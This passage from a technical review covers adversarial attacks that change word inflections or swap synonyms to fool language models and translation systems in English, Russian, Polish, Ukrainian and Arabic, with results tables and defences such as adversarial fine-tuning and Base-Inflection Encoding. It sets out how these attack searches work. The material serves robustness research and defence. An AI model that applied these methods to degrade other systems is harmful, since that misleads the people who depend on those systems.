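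Changes from "is" or "are" to "am" or "been" accounted for 48% of the implausible examples. An invented example is "When been the suspended team scheduled to return?" A tester can avoid most of these changes by removing "am" and "been" from the candidates for "is" and "are".

Raters also judged how likely the two versions were to have the same meaning. The unrestricted group considered this at least somewhat likely in 93% of ratings for the questions and 94% for the news sentences, compared with 84% and 89% for native US raters. The model may not have caused all of the changes in meaning.

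Tan and colleagues asked about plausibility in a way that probably made a favourable answer more likely. Their form listed "L2 speaker" as an option so that raters would consider it. Someone asked only whether the sentence looked natural might have said no. Raters also saw the original sentence, which may have helped them understand an altered one that would have confused them on its own. Tan and colleagues argue that seeing the original also made impossible errors easier to notice. They did not test a version without the original, so the overall effect of showing it is unknown.

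They also report no ratings of unaltered sentences. This makes the 6% or 14% of "no human" ratings hard to interpret, because some raters might have given the same rating to ordinary questions from the dataset.

### Forms that are regular in other varieties

A form that is wrong in Standard English may follow the rules of another variety of English. Tan and colleagues give examples from African American English and Colloquial Singapore English, taken from work by the linguists Walt Wolfram and Jakob Leimgruber. MORPHEUS could produce any of the forms below by changing one word of the standard sentence.

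| Variety | Example | Standard form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | They seen it | saw | "Seen" serves as the past tense |
| African American English | They run there yesterday | ran | "Run" serves as the past tense |
| African American English | The folks was there | were | "Was" goes with a plural subject |
| Colloquial Singapore English | He want to see how we talk | wants | The verb has no "-s" after "he" |
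| Colloquial Singapore English | It look very cheap | looks | The verb has no "-s" after "it" |

"The folks was there" is grammatical in African American English, so a speaker of that variety who writes it has not made a mistake in trying to write "The folks were there". An L2 speaker, by contrast, may be aiming for the standard form and produce it only some of the time. A grammar checker set to American English does not distinguish the two cases and would ideally flag both.

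The existence of these varieties does not make every MORPHEUS output realistic. None of Tan and colleagues' dialect examples has a past tense after "to" ("to returned") or a plural after "a" ("a common identities"). A sentence with several changes may also combine forms that no single variety uses together. To claim that a test represents a particular dialect, a tester would need evidence that speakers of that dialect use the forms in the test, and preferably the judgment of some of those speakers.

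The MORPHEUS ratings do not provide this evidence. Speakers of African American English are native speakers, but a rater who does not know the dialect might attribute one of its sentences to a learner. The form had no option for "a native speaker of another dialect". The results therefore support the claim about L2 speakers better than the claim about dialects.

### Whether ungrammatical examples are valid

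Chiang and Lee count altered texts with new grammatical errors as invalid, although they accept that changing a word's form keeps the meaning and may leave the text readable. They argue that invalid examples are not reasonable inputs, so a model's failure on them shows little about its weaknesses. This conflicts with the position of Tan and colleagues, who argued two years earlier that many people do write such forms and that a model should cope with them.

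The main disagreement is about what counts as a reasonable input, which depends on where a system gets its text. Chiang and Lee mostly examined attacks on a classifier of published news. Editors rarely let through a headline like "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Voted", so failing on it matters little in practice. TFAdjusted is also supposed to produce grammatical text. If many of its successes are ungrammatical, its success rate is too high by its own standard, and Chiang and Lee are right to object.

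Question answering is different because anyone may type the question. If someone asks "When is the suspended team schedule to return?", the system should find the answer even if a grammar checker flags the wording. Tan and colleagues therefore have the better argument for tests of such systems.

But their argument only covers errors that people make, and MORPHEUS searches for the most damaging forms, not the most common ones. The ratings do not solve this problem. People think someone could have written most of the sentences, but a possible error can still be extremely rare. Tests on text by L2 and dialect speakers give more direct evidence.

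Morris et al. and Dyrmishi et al. both say that the right criteria depend on the use. The choice of question and readers therefore depends on the purpose of the test.

| Purpose of the test | Question for readers | Suitable readers |
|---|---|---|
| Can fake reviews pass a filter and convince customers? | Has someone tampered with this text? | Typical customers, who see each text alone |
| Can a plagiarised essay avoid detection and still read well? | Did the changes introduce errors? | People who know the required variety of English, with both versions visible |
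| Does a system work for L2 speakers? | Would an L2 speaker write this? | L2 speakers and language teachers |
| Does a system work for speakers of a dialect? | Do people say or write this in your dialect? | Speakers of that dialect |
| Did the model really make a mistake? | What is the correct answer for the altered text? | People who can do the task, without seeing the original |

All of these tests should include some unaltered texts so that the tester can see how often readers object to ordinary writing. Where grammar matters, the instructions should name the variety of English.

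## Languages with richer inflection

English mostly uses word order to show who does what to whom. In "The coach supported the player", readers know that the coach gave the support because "coach" comes before the verb. Russian, Polish and Turkish mark these roles with case endings on the nouns, so an attack that changes only endings can change the roles. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) notes that languages with rich inflection tend to put most or all of a word's grammatical information into its form. A model therefore has less grammatical information to use when the form is wrong.

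Words in these languages also have more forms. *A Study of Morphological Robustness of Neural Machine Translation* (Jayanthi and Pratapa, 2021) uses dictionaries that list an average of about 5 forms per lemma for German, 12 for Russian and 60 for Turkish. A sentence with eight eligible words, each with 12 forms, has about 430 million possible versions.

In languages with richer inflection, more words have to agree with each other. In English, "The film ended" can become "The films ended" without an error. Russian past-tense verbs agree with their subjects, so changing only the noun in "film zakonchilsya" produces the ungrammatical "filmy zakonchilsya". The verb would also have to change to "zakonchilis". Russian adjectives must match their nouns in gender, number and case. Many single-word changes that leave an English sentence grammatical would therefore make a Russian sentence ungrammatical.

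### Swapping the subject and the object

Two changes together can leave a Russian sentence grammatical but reverse its meaning. Jayanthi and Pratapa give this example, in which the nominative case marks the subject and the accusative marks the object:

| Version | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | trener | polnostyu | podderzhal | igroka |
| Meaning | coach (nominative) | fully | supported | player (accusative) |
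| Altered | trenera | polnostyu | podderzhal | igrok |
| Meaning | coach (accusative) | fully | supported | player (nominative) |

The original means "The coach fully supported the player." In the altered version, the player supports the coach, although the lemmas and their order are the same. Tan and colleagues argue that inflection preserves a word's meaning, which is true of "coach" and "player" here, but the meaning of the sentence changes.

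The translation system handled the change correctly, producing "The coach was fully supported by the player." This shares no sequence of more than two words with the translation of the original, so it would count as a bad failure under a metric such as BLEU. The same problem affected some of the English–French results, but it is more serious when an ending can reverse the roles.

Changing the case of only one of the two nouns would leave the sentence with two nominatives or none, which is normally an error. An attack that checks grammar after every change would therefore probably never reach this example, though one that checks only the finished sentence would accept it.

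### How MORPHEUS-MULTILINGUAL works

Jayanthi and Pratapa built MORPHEUS-MULTILINGUAL to test translation from other languages into English. It takes its word forms from UniMorph, a collection of dictionaries that label forms the same way in every language. Each entry has a lemma, a form and the form's grammatical features. For example, *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) lists four entries for the English form "saw", including the past tense of "see" and the singular noun.

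The UniMorph release described in *UniMorph 4.0* (2022) covers 183 languages and includes 769,000 derivations in 30 languages, so a tester could also use it to generate derivational swaps. Jayanthi and Pratapa used an earlier release and changed only the inflections of nouns, adjectives and verbs (in German, only nouns and verbs).

The attack has four steps:

1. List the available forms of every eligible word in the sentence.
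2. Choose one form at random for each of these words.
3. Repeat this 50 times to get a pool of altered sentences.
4. Translate them all and keep the one whose translation has the lowest chrF score against a human reference.

If no altered sentence scores lower than the original, the program keeps the original. Jayanthi and Pratapa chose chrF because it gives partial credit when the output contains a different form of the right word.

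Unlike the steps of the original MORPHEUS search, the 50 random versions don't depend on each other, so a system can translate them in batches. This cut the running time by a factor of almost 20. But each version may change many words at once, including some that have nothing to do with the failure. The median Russian sentence had five changed words, while the next highest median, for Turkish, was one.

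Some of the changed forms are not real words. When a word is missing from the UniMorph dictionary, a program trained on the dictionaries generates its forms, and Jayanthi and Pratapa required only 80% accuracy from this program for a language to qualify. One of their German examples has "wissten" instead of "wussten", the past tense of "wissen" (to know). In an Estonian example, "laste" (children's) became "laptegs", which is not a word either. Part of the measured damage may therefore come from misspellings.

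### Results for translation into English

Jayanthi and Pratapa trained a separate translation system for each of 11 languages on TED talk transcripts. The table shows BLEU scores before and after the attack. The last column gives the noise ratio, which compares the change in the output with the change in the input.

| Language | Training sentences | Original | Attacked | Decrease | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
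| Hebrew | 211,000 | 40.06 | 33.94 | 15% | 1.56 |
| Russian | 208,000 | 25.64 | 11.70 | 54% | 1.03 |
| Turkish | 182,000 | 27.77 | 18.90 | 32% | 1.43 |
| German | 168,000 | 34.15 | 31.29 | 8% | 1.82 |
| Ukrainian | 108,000 | 25.83 | 25.66 | 1% | 2.96 |
| Czech | 103,000 | 29.35 | 26.58 | 9% | 2.11 |
| Swedish | 56,000 | 36.93 | 36.84 | 0% | 3.48 |
| Lithuanian | 41,000 | 18.88 | 18.82 | 0% | 3.42 |
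| Slovenian | 19,000 | 11.53 | 10.48 | 9% | 3.23 |
| Georgian | 13,000 | 5.83 | 4.92 | 16% | 2.49 |
| Estonian | 10,000 | 6.68 | 6.53 | 2% | 4.72 |

The last three systems translated badly even before the attack, so their results are hard to interpret. Estonian is the only Uralic language in the test, and Turkish is the only Turkic one.

Jayanthi and Pratapa attacked two much stronger ready-made systems, which had been among the best in a 2019 news translation competition. The Russian system's score fell 52%, from 38.33 to 18.50 BLEU, and the German system's fell 31%, from 48.40 to 33.43.

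Some of the failures are real translation errors. After the attack changed the form of three words in the Russian for "In general, corporal punishment is not uncommon", the system translated the sentence as "We don't have corporal punishment at all". Other cases are less clear. In "Die Schießereien haben nicht aufgehört" (The shootings have not stopped), the attack changed "haben" to "habe", and the system added "he said" to the translation. German uses "habe" for reported speech, so the addition has some basis in the altered text, even though "habe" is singular and the subject is plural.

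The search also accounts for much of the damage. Jayanthi and Pratapa divided each sentence's drop in chrF score equally among its changed words and features. A change of noun case lowered the score by an average of 6.65% in the Russian sentences that the attack kept, but by only 1.20% across all the random versions it tried. The figures for Turkish were 14.39% and 2.37%.

### The noise ratio

To separate mistakes from correct translations of a changed meaning, Jayanthi and Pratapa used a measure from Anastasopoulos (2019), who introduced it in *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT* (neural machine translation). Let s be the original sentence and s' the altered one, and let t and t' be the system's translations of them. The noise ratio is

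NR = (100 − BLEU(t, t')) / (100 − BLEU(s, s'))

The ratio divides the change in the output by the change in the input. If the two inputs have a BLEU score of 60 against each other and the two outputs score 58.8, the ratio is (100 − 58.8) / (100 − 60) = 41.2 / 40 = 1.03. Calculating it requires no human translation.

Russian's ratio of 1.03 therefore suggests that the output changed about as much as the input did. The BLEU score fell by more than half because the attack changed the Russian sentences heavily, not because the system magnified small changes. Jayanthi and Pratapa conclude that the Russian system is quite robust.

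This conclusion depends on how the system should have handled the changed endings. Jayanthi and Pratapa treat a ratio of about 1 as ideal, which makes sense if the new endings change the meaning. Anastasopoulos studied mistakes by learners of English, which leave the intended meaning the same. A perfect system would translate the correct and incorrect versions identically, giving a ratio of 0. He found an average of about 2.5 for English–German translation, so the system magnified the learners' errors. A ratio of 1.03 is good for the sentence about the coach but not for a sentence with a simple agreement error, and the Russian test contains both kinds.

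The ratio also has a ceiling that favours heavily edited text. Its numerator cannot exceed 100. If every third word of a sentence changes, no three-word sequence survives, so BLEU(s, s') is 0 without smoothing and the ratio cannot exceed 1, however bad the translation is. The median Russian sentence has five changed words, so many may be near this limit.

The same effect complicates the finding that systems with more training data have lower ratios. Jayanthi and Pratapa report a very strong correlation, but several of the languages with the most data were also the ones the attack changed most. Georgian had far less training data than Swedish, Lithuanian or Ukrainian, yet it had a lower ratio than all three. The attack changed the Georgian sentences considerably and those in the other three languages only a little. More data may well help. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against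 Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that models handled typing errors better in languages with plenty of data and a Latin script. Testing this for inflection would require comparing systems on sentences with the same number of changes.

### Dictionary size and morphological richness

Russian and Ukrainian have similar grammar, but the attack lowered the BLEU score by 54% for Russian and 1% for Ukrainian. Jayanthi and Pratapa attribute such differences to the attack's dictionaries. The Russian dictionary has about 28,000 lemmas, compared with 15,000 for German, 3,500 for Turkish and fewer than 1,000 for Estonian. The attack can change more words when it has a larger dictionary, and BLEU fell further where it changed a larger share of the words.

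They measured morphological richness by dividing the number of lemmas in a dictionary by the number of forms, so a lower figure means more forms per lemma. For the four Slavic languages, their figures for the vocabulary of the TED talks work out as follows:

| Language | Forms per lemma | Decrease in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 12.2 | 9% |
| Slovenian | 11.5 | 9% |
| Russian | 9.3 | 54% |
| Ukrainian | 7.0 | 1% |

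Richness did not predict the decrease in BLEU or, across the full set of languages, the noise ratio. But this is weak evidence that richness makes no difference. The attack hardly changed the Ukrainian, Swedish, Lithuanian and Estonian sentences, so their small decreases in BLEU don't show how well the systems would handle wrong endings.

A fairer comparison would fix the number of changed words. Jayanthi and Pratapa came close to this when they grouped the altered sentences by number of changes and measured the share of translations that stayed exactly the same. This share fell quickly towards zero as the changes increased, especially for Ukrainian, though it stayed reasonable for Russian even with many changes. The Ukrainian system may therefore be more fragile than the Russian one, despite its tiny loss in BLEU.

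### Errors by real learners

Jayanthi and Pratapa also tested the two competition systems on texts by learners of German and Russian. They applied all the corrections that came with the texts except those for errors in word form, then compared the translation of this partly corrected text with the translation of the fully corrected text. A score of 100 means the remaining errors made no difference to the translation.

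The systems scored 89.60 BLEU on German and 85.77 on Russian. After looking at examples, Jayanthi and Pratapa judged that the systems were quite robust and that most changes in the output were justified.

These scores cannot be compared directly with the losses under attack, because they use the system's own output as the reference, while the attack results use human translations. Jayanthi and Pratapa also don't report how many sentences still contained an error, and any sentence without one would score 100 and raise the average. Even so, the results suggest that ordinary learner errors do much less harm than the attack. This is plausible because the attack picks the worst of 50 versions and often changes several words.

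The English results from Anastasopoulos are less reassuring, although they cover all types of error. The translation stayed exactly the same about 32% of the time when the sentence had one error and 13% of the time when it had two. Errors of verb inflection and agreement were among the easiest to recover from, with a recovery rate of 22%, compared with 11% for the average type of error and 3% for a wrong conjunction.

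### Polish, Czech and English classifiers

Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages*, asked whether models for highly inflected languages are easier to fool in general. They attacked BERT-type classifiers for Polish, Czech and English with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger (which misspells words or replaces them with near neighbours) and WordNetTextFooler (which takes synonyms from WordNet and allows for their inflection). None of these attacks is limited to changing word forms. Candidates needed a sentence similarity of at least 0.9, but Walkowiak and colleagues list no grammar check.

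The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Language | TextBugger | TextFooler | WordNetTextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | English | 1.90 | 8.44 | 2.78 | 2.36 |
| Topic | Polish | 5.10 | 8.54 | 5.10 | 2.03 |
| Topic | Czech | 5.38 | 10.84 | 0.86 | 4.23 |
| Sentiment | English | 10.33 | 19.69 | 9.38 | 4.46 |
| Sentiment | Polish | 7.66 | 9.72 | 4.13 | 2.81 |
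| Sentiment | Czech | 7.99 | 22.62 | 1.84 | 3.04 |

(Walkowiak and colleagues name TextBugger as the most damaging attack, but in their table it is TextFooler on every dataset. Either the text or the column headings must be wrong.)

They conclude that the English model was more robust than the Polish one in classifying topics and less robust in classifying sentiment. Both patterns have exceptions, and neither comparison isolates the effect of inflection. For example, the English topic classifier sorted news items averaging 38 words into 4 categories, while the Polish one sorted Wikipedia texts averaging 186 words into 34.

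### Inflected and syncretic nouns

For a closer comparison, Walkowiak and colleagues trained one multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, to judge sentiment in both Polish and English. They then looked for the parts of the model that process inflection.

The method relies on syncretic nouns, which use the same form for more than one grammatical case. In the Polish example, a children's club offers "wieczorne mini disco" (an evening mini disco), where "disco" has the same form in every case. The parallel version uses "imprezy" (parties), a form of "impreza", whose ending changes with its grammatical role. Both versions replace the original noun with a synonym, but only the second introduces a regular case ending.

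Walkowiak and colleagues made three sets of 244 text pairs. Each pair has a clean text and a version in which one noun is replaced by a syncretic Polish noun, an inflected Polish noun or an English synonym. They kept only pairs in which the replacement changed the model's prediction. They used a language model to expand the sets so that each text appeared ten times with different nouns. Each set therefore contains far fewer than 244 independent texts.

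They analysed the pairs with edge attribution patching. This method treats the model as a network of components and identifies which connections between them matter for a task. A connection's effect can be measured directly by running the model on the clean text, replacing the signal on that connection with the signal from the altered text, and seeing how much the prediction changes. Doing this for every connection would take too long. Edge attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from a few runs by multiplying the difference between the two signals by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to the signal on that connection.

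The connections with the highest scores form a "circuit". To test a circuit, the researchers ran the model on clean text but fed every connection outside the circuit the signal from the altered text. If the model still gave the right answer, the circuit was enough for the task. The next table shows the percentage scores for the smallest circuits, which have 50 connections.

| Test | Syncretic Polish | Inflected Polish | English |
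|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.2 | 89.1 | 85.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 67.2 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| TextBugger | 56.0 | 85.7 | 77.0 |
| TextFooler | 55.0 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| WordNetTextFooler | 62.1 | 81.9 | 73.4 |

The inflected circuit did best in every test. It also had five attention heads (components that move information between words) in the model's first layer that the syncretic circuit lacked. Walkowiak and colleagues suggest that these heads are specific to inflection and help the model withstand attacks.

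But the inflected circuit was already 19 points ahead of the syncretic one without an attack. TextFooler lowered its score by 21.6 points, compared with 15.2 for the syncretic circuit and 18.8 for the English one. The circuits with 75 to 300 connections scored between 44% and 60% without an attack, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Walkowiak and colleagues' averages over all sizes also favour the inflected circuit, but they consist mostly of these near-random results. The synonyms also differ in more than their endings, so the extra heads could be responding to the vocabulary. Switching off the five heads and testing whether the model still recognises case would give more direct evidence.

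Other research shows that models store information about inflection. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of modern language models. The classifiers could identify a word's inflection from every layer, and Russian and German were among the languages with the clearest results. Rare inflections caused most of the errors.

### Checking grammar in Ukrainian and Arabic

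A synonym attack in an inflected language has to put each replacement into the right form. Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack to Ukrainian. They first tried ordinary Ukrainian word embeddings, but a word's nearest neighbours were often its other forms or its opposites. The 15 nearest neighbours of the word for "good" included "not good" and "bad". Chiang and Lee had already found word forms displacing synonyms using English tools and data, and the Ukrainian result suggests that the problem is not limited to English.

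Mudryi and Ignatenko therefore gave TextFooler a synonym dictionary and used the program pymorphy2 to inflect each synonym to match the original word. They also removed candidates that were only other forms of the original word. They then reviewed 100 altered texts for each attack and dataset. The attacks included a simpler one that replaced a single word.

| Attack | Acceptable | Wrong meaning | Ungrammatical |
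|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 23–40% | 48–68% | 8–12% |
| TextFooler | 38–51% | 40–57% | 5–9% |
| BERT-Attack | 36–42% | 54–61% | 0–6% |

Matching the forms seems to have prevented most grammatical errors, and wrong meanings became the main problem. In one review, BERT-Attack changed "very nice cookie" to "very nice milk". Both nouns are neuter in Ukrainian, so the adjective still agreed. However, each text has only one label, so some texts labeled as having the wrong meaning may also have been ungrammatical.

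*Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Alshahrani et al., 2024) uses a part-of-speech tagger to keep replacements grammatical. This cannot guarantee agreement, since an Arabic adjective must match its noun in gender, number and definiteness. Alshahrani et al. mention an earlier attack that deliberately breaks this agreement by changing the form of adjectives.

They also asked four native speakers, two of them with degrees in Arabic, to rate the grammar of 150 altered hotel reviews and their originals from 1 to 5. The raters did not know which reviews had been altered. The altered reviews got 92% to 98% of the originals' average score from the two raters with degrees, and 95% to 99% from the other two. These percentages compare average ratings and don't measure how many of the altered reviews had new errors.

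Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, state that an altered text should have no more grammatical errors than the original. For their own attacks, they list accuracy, success rate, amount of change and semantic similarity as measures, but no measure of grammar.

Testers can use UniMorph to build a test for a grammar checker in one of these languages. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* uses UniMorph's dictionaries to make pairs of sentences in which a change of inflection makes one sentence ungrammatical. Such pairs would show which agreement errors a checker misses. They would not help with a case swap like the one with the coach and the player, because the altered sentence is correct Russian. Someone who reads Russian has to compare it with the original to catch the swap.

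## Reducing the damage, and how newer models fare

A developer who can retrain a model can make it more tolerant of wrong inflections, either by training it on altered sentences or by changing how it splits up words. In 2020, both kinds of retraining recovered most of the performance that question-answering models lost to MORPHEUS. Someone who can only use a model through an online service can correct a text's grammar before sending it. There is less evidence on large language models. Researchers have tested them on learner English and dialects, but none of the tests below involved searching for the inflections that do the most damage.

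### Fine-tuning on altered text

To avoid running MORPHEUS on the whole training set, Tan and colleagues counted how often each inflection appeared in the test examples where the attack had lowered the score. They then randomly changed the inflections of words in the training set, using these counts as weights and keeping each word's part of speech the same. For example, if plural nouns were twice as common as singular ones in the successful attacks, "team" would become "teams" about two times out of three.

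Without querying the model, the program added four altered copies of each example to the training set, making it five times as large. Tan and colleagues then gave the already trained SpanBERT one more epoch of training, or one pass through the enlarged set. They also tried four epochs, and did the same with Transformer-big, their English–French translation model.

| Test | Extra epochs | Unaltered text | Sentences from the first attack | Fresh attack |
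|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, answerable questions (F1) | 0 | 88.52 | 69.47 | 69.47 |
| | 1 | 86.80 | 85.17 | 82.76 |
| | 4 | 86.15 | 84.93 | 82.92 |
| SpanBERT, all questions (F1) | 0 | 87.71 | 73.26 | 73.26 |
| | 1 | 86.00 | 84.72 | 82.41 |
| | 4 | 87.08 | 85.93 | 84.71 |
| Transformer-big (BLEU) | 0 | 43.16 | 20.57 | 20.57 |
| | 1 | 39.84 | 31.79 | 31.43 |
| | 4 | 40.60 | 31.99 | 30.82 |

The last column matters most because a model may handle the sentences from an old attack and still fail on new ones. Under a fresh attack, one epoch of training recovered 13.3 of the 19.1 points that SpanBERT had lost on answerable questions, but lowered its score on unaltered text by 1.7 points. Three more epochs made little difference on the answerable questions.

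Transformer-big gained about 11 points under attack but lost 3.3 on unaltered text. The loss may occur because the training pairs an altered English sentence with the original French translation. If "child" replaces "children" and the French stays plural, the model learns to rely less on number, which it needs for ordinary sentences. That loss may be unacceptable for a translation service whose users mostly write standard English.

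Tan and colleagues compare their method to treating a symptom, since developers have to repeat it for every dataset they train a model on. The evaluation also isn't fully independent of the training, because the inflection counts came from attacks on the same test questions. This probably matters little, since the training used only the overall frequencies from those attacks.

### Adding examples from synonym attacks

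Morris and colleagues tried a similar defence with synonym attacks, but it did not significantly improve robustness. They attacked the 9,595 film reviews in the MR training set, which gave them 7,382 successful examples from TextFooler and 825 from TFAdjusted. They then trained BERT for 10 epochs on the original reviews plus one set or the other, repeating this with five random seeds, and attacked the new models on 1,000 test reviews. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

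Jin and colleagues reported that training on TextFooler's examples made models more robust. Morris and colleagues later found that robustness varied a lot between seeds and even between epochs, so they suggested that the gain may have come from a single lucky run. Tan and colleagues also report only one score per setting, but their 13-point gain is large, and they found a similar benefit for BERT in a follow-up paper.

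The amount of added data may explain why the two defences had such different results. TFAdjusted's examples enlarged the training set by only 9%, while Tan and colleagues enlarged theirs by 400%. Inflection is also easier to train against, because an English word has only a few forms, while TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours for each word. But the two experiments used different models, tasks and attacks, so these explanations are uncertain. Many of TFAdjusted's examples probably change word forms, but Morris and colleagues did not run MORPHEUS on their retrained models, so we don't know whether those examples would protect against an attack on inflection.

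### Base-Inflection Encoding

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into words and pieces of words. Tokenizers usually choose these pieces by frequency, without using grammar. One might split "danced" into "dance" and "d", but "dancing" into "danc" and "ing", and treat "take" and "took" as two unrelated units. The model then has to learn from examples that "take" and "took", or "danced" and "dancing", are forms of the same word.

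Tan and colleagues' *Mind Your Inflections!* introduces Base-Inflection Encoding, which makes the connection explicit. For each noun, verb and adjective, a tagger identifies the inflection and LemmInflect finds the lemma. The encoder then replaces the word with its lemma, followed by a symbol for the inflection. Uninflected words get no symbol. An ordinary tokenizer processes the result, so the method can still handle rare words.

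The table shows how this would work for the question about the suspended team, if the tagger chooses the tags shown. The other words do not change.

| Original word | Encoded as | Altered word | Encoded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | be + VBZ | are | be + VBP |
| suspended | suspend + VBN | suspended | suspend + VBN |
| team | team | team | team |
| scheduled | schedule + VBN | schedule | schedule |
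| return | return | returned | return + VBD |

All five lemmas are the same in both versions, and only the grammar symbols differ. The model can still use the symbols when grammar matters, but a wrong ending no longer changes how the tokenizer represents the rest of the word.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with and without the encoding and ran MORPHEUS on each version. They also compared the encoding with adversarial fine-tuning, which uses four altered copies. The SQuAD scores below are F1 on answerable questions, and the MultiNLI scores are accuracy. "New genres" means types of text not in the MultiNLI training data.

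| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Under attack | MultiNLI | Under attack | MultiNLI, new genres | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 74.58 | 61.37 | 83.44 | 58.70 | 83.59 | 59.75 |
| Encoding | 74.50 | 71.33 | 83.01 | 76.11 | 83.50 | 76.64 |
| Encoding, one more epoch | 75.46 | 72.56 | 82.21 | 81.05 | 83.36 | 81.04 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 79.07 | 72.21 | 83.86 | 83.87 | 83.86 | 75.77 |

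The encoding raised scores under attack by 10 to 17 points and lowered scores on unaltered text by less than half a point. It also needs no additional training examples. Adversarial fine-tuning did better on unaltered text, probably because the larger training set gave the model many more updates.

In the table, BERT scored 83.87% on MultiNLI under attack after adversarial fine-tuning, slightly above its 83.86% without an attack. The score under attack looks wrong, because MORPHEUS keeps a change only if it raises the loss, so it should almost never turn a wrong answer into a right one. Tan and colleagues rely on this score when they conclude that adversarial fine-tuning protects a model less well on unfamiliar genres, where the score under attack was 8 points lower.

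For English–German translation, the encoding raised the BLEU score from 14.71 to 17.77 under attack and from 29.13 to 29.61 on unaltered text. The recovery under attack was much smaller than for the other tasks. When Tan and colleagues removed the grammatical information by replacing all the grammar symbols with a single dummy symbol, the score under attack rose further, to 20.91, but the score on unaltered text fell to 28.14.

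The researchers also trained BERT further on Wikipedia and books, with and without the encoding, and tested how well it predicted hidden words in two dialect collections, interviews with African Americans and posts from a Singaporean technology forum. They measured this by pseudo-perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. With enough training, the encoded model's pseudo-perplexity fell to between 50% and 65% of the standard model's, although neither had trained on the dialect collections. The encoded model did slightly worse on Standard English, which suggests that its advantage on dialects didn't arise just because grammar symbols may be easier to predict than words.

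Tan and colleagues measured word prediction because few datasets test specific tasks in these dialects. This measure is indirect, since better word prediction may not lead to better answers for dialect speakers.

The encoding's main weakness is the tagger, which can make mistakes on ungrammatical text. For example, the tagger labelled "turns" in "it could turns out even better" as a singular noun, so the encoder did not split the word. Other languages need their own taggers, and the encoded text is longer, though always less than twice as long for English. The encoding also changes the model's input format, so a developer has to fine-tune the model to use it. People who can only send text to someone else's model therefore cannot use the encoding.

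### Correcting the grammar first

A grammar correction model can repair a text before the main model reads it. This defence works with any main model and needs no retraining. The reviewers of the first MORPHEUS paper suggested it, and Tan and colleagues agreed that it would probably help but did not test it. They objected that a second model needs its own training data and maintenance and would double the computing needed for each text. They also worried that institutions with limited resources would leave it out, which would disadvantage minority users. Adversarial fine-tuning needs nothing extra once training is finished. The computing would double only if the two models were of similar size, so a small corrector in front of a large language model would add relatively little.

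Correction can also change what a writer meant, especially in a dialect. In African American English, "he be working" usually means that he works regularly. A corrector designed for Standard English might change it to "he is working", which means that he is working now. Learners' writing carries a similar risk when an error can be corrected in more than one way. "The player train every day" could be about one player or several, and the corrector might pick the wrong meaning. Passing both the original and the corrected text to the main model would reduce this risk.

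Anyone who tests this defence should attack the corrector and the main model together, which can reveal errors that the corrector misses. Attacking the main model alone will produce errors that the corrector may easily remove.

### How translation models handle a wrong form

Some models already partly correct wrong word forms internally. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2025) examines this in four translation models: OPUS-MT, M2M100, MBART and NLLB. Each has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which produces the translation.

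They took speeches from the European Parliament and added one error per sentence where possible: a wrong article, a wrong preposition or a noun with the wrong number. They compared three versions of each model: the original, one fine-tuned on unaltered speeches and one fine-tuned on speeches with errors. The second version shows how much of any improvement comes from training on parliamentary speeches rather than on errors. Fine-tuning updated only the encoder.

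For English–Spanish translation, a single error lowered the original models' scores by 0.66 to 1.36 points on COMET, a neural measure of translation quality. After fine-tuning on the same type of error, the loss was 0.01 to 0.29 points. An appendix reports the same experiment with MORPHEUS, which can change several words in a sentence. The table shows the loss in COMET points for noun-number errors and for MORPHEUS.

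| Model | Noun number, original | Tuned on clean text | Tuned on errors | MORPHEUS, original | Tuned on clean text | Tuned on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 0.50 |
| M2M100 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 0.08 | 4.18 | 3.94 | 0.22 |
| MBART | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 3.69 | 3.61 | 0.19 |
| NLLB | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 3.40 | 3.36 | 0.19 |

Across all five language pairs, MORPHEUS lowered the original models' scores by 2.63 to 5.06 points, and those of models fine-tuned on its errors by 0.10 to 0.75. Fine-tuning on clean text barely reduced the drop, so the improvement came from training on the errors. On unaltered English–Spanish text, the models tuned on errors scored at most 0.2 points below the originals, and two scored higher.

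The MORPHEUS result may look better than it is. Issam and colleagues do not say whether they ran a fresh attack on each fine-tuned model. In the SpanBERT experiment, a fresh attack did somewhat more damage than the old sentences, and the same could be true here.

Issam and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors from each encoder layer to detect the wrong word. Its accuracy generally rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off, but in the models tuned on errors it fell in the later layers. The distance between the vectors for the wrong word and those for the correct one usually shrank from layer to layer, and in the models tuned on errors it ended up close to zero. The researchers conclude that the encoder first detects the wrong form and then moves its representation towards the correct one.

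Noun number was hard to detect in English, where the classifier's F1 score peaked at 0.48, compared with 0.84 for French. Issam and colleagues point out that French articles and adjectives show whether a noun should be plural. In English, changing "the film" to "the films" often leaves a correct sentence, so the encoder may have no error to detect. Training it to translate both sentences the same way could teach it to ignore a real difference in meaning. The scores on unaltered text suggest this did little harm, perhaps because the surrounding words often make the number clear.

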